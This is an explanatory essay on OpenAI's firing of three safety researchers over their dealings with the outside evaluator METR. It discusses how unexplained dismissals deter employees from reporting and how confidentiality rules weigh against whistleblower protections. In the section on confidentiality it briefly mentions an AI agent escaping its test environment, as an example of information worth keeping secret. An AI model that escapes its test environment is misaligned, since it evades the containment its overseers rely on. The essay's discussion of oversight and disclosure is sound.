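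The three fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, although critics say the program gives less access than Altman had pledged. On October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still relied on the October 9 statement for OpenAI's side. No court, regulator or outside investigator appears to have published a finding on why the three lost their jobs.

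California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without enough safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case could reveal internal records, but a court could decide those claims without considering the dismissals.

### How an unexplained dismissal affects colleagues

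Employees who watch a colleague leave have to guess whether they could be next. In an earlier example, an employee expected a benefit of 30 points from raising a concern. Suppose she counts dismissal as a loss of 400 points and thinks speaking up carries a 5% risk of it. Her expected harm is 20 points, less than the expected benefit, so she speaks up.

Then the company dismisses an outspoken colleague without explaining why. She thinks there is one chance in four that it was retaliation. If it was, she puts her own risk at 20%, and if it wasn't, at 5% as before. Her new estimate is

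0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 8.75%

Her expected harm rises to 35 points, so she stays silent, even though she puts the odds at three to one that the company had a proper reason for the dismissal. A dismissal can therefore deter people from reporting even when it is justified.

Uncertainty about the rules can do similar damage. If employees don't know which of Korbak's messages to METR crossed a line, the safest course is to tell METR as little as possible and withhold even things it is entitled to hear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. OpenAI and Anthropic employees shared their fears with reporters in November, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. But people who talk to reporters anonymously may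 do so because they no longer trust internal channels.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in early 2026, after she opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied. A dismissal soon after a disagreement could follow from either misconduct or retaliation, so outsiders can't tell which it was from the timing alone.

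Companies have some good reasons not to explain a dismissal. A public accusation could harm the former employee or lead to a defamation suit, and the evidence may be confidential. Most US employers also have no general duty to give a reason for dismissing someone.

OpenAI could reassure its staff without publishing the evidence. An outside lawyer with no other work for the company could examine the three cases and tell the board's committee whether the employees broke a clear rule, whether others had broken it without penalty, and whether their safety work influenced the decision. The committee could publish the answers without the details. This would work only if employees trusted the lawyer and the committee. OpenAI could also clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations, as Korbak and colleagues asked. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the group's recommendations,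 but engineers cannot tell from that statement what they may send to such organizations.

### What confidentiality rules protect

AI developers have some information that should stay secret. A description of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone cause another escape. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, could run the model without its safeguards. Bullock and Arnold, who favor stronger protections for whistleblowers, accept that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors.

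Joshua Achiam objected to the "Right to Warn" letter's request to protect employees who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. In comments that thezvi quoted, Achiam argued that disclosing such information could be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions, and that the proposed policy would let safety staff disclose it at their own discretion. He thought it also threatened an informal bargain in the field, under which employees could warn publicly about AI as long as they kept company secrets. If executives expect leaks, they may tell their safety staff less, and those staff will then notice fewer problems.

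That is a serious objection, but the signers accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body, once such a process existed. The disagreement is partly about what to do until then and partly about who decides that a process has failed. An employee may mistake a reasonable refusal for a failure, and a company has a strong incentive to say that its process works. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, also thought that the signers were asking for a lot and that their request was not obviously a good idea.

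Achiam's argument doesn't justify the 2024 exit terms, because banning criticism based on public facts protects a company's reputation but no technical secrets. The argument also doesn't support punishing an employee for writing to the company's own directors, who are entitled to know what the company is doing.

Sharing information with outside assessors is harder to judge, because they may need sensitive details and may also work with competitors. A company could list the kinds of material that always need approval, name someone who must answer requests within a day, and keep a record of each answer. An engineer who followed that procedure could later prove she had permission. The person approving requests should not be the manager whose test is in question, who could otherwise block evidence the assessor needs.

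Many safety concerns can be reported with little secret detail. For example, an engineer can tell the board's committee that a test for biological weapons abilities was invalid, which setting was wrong, and when the release is due, without including any of the model's answers.
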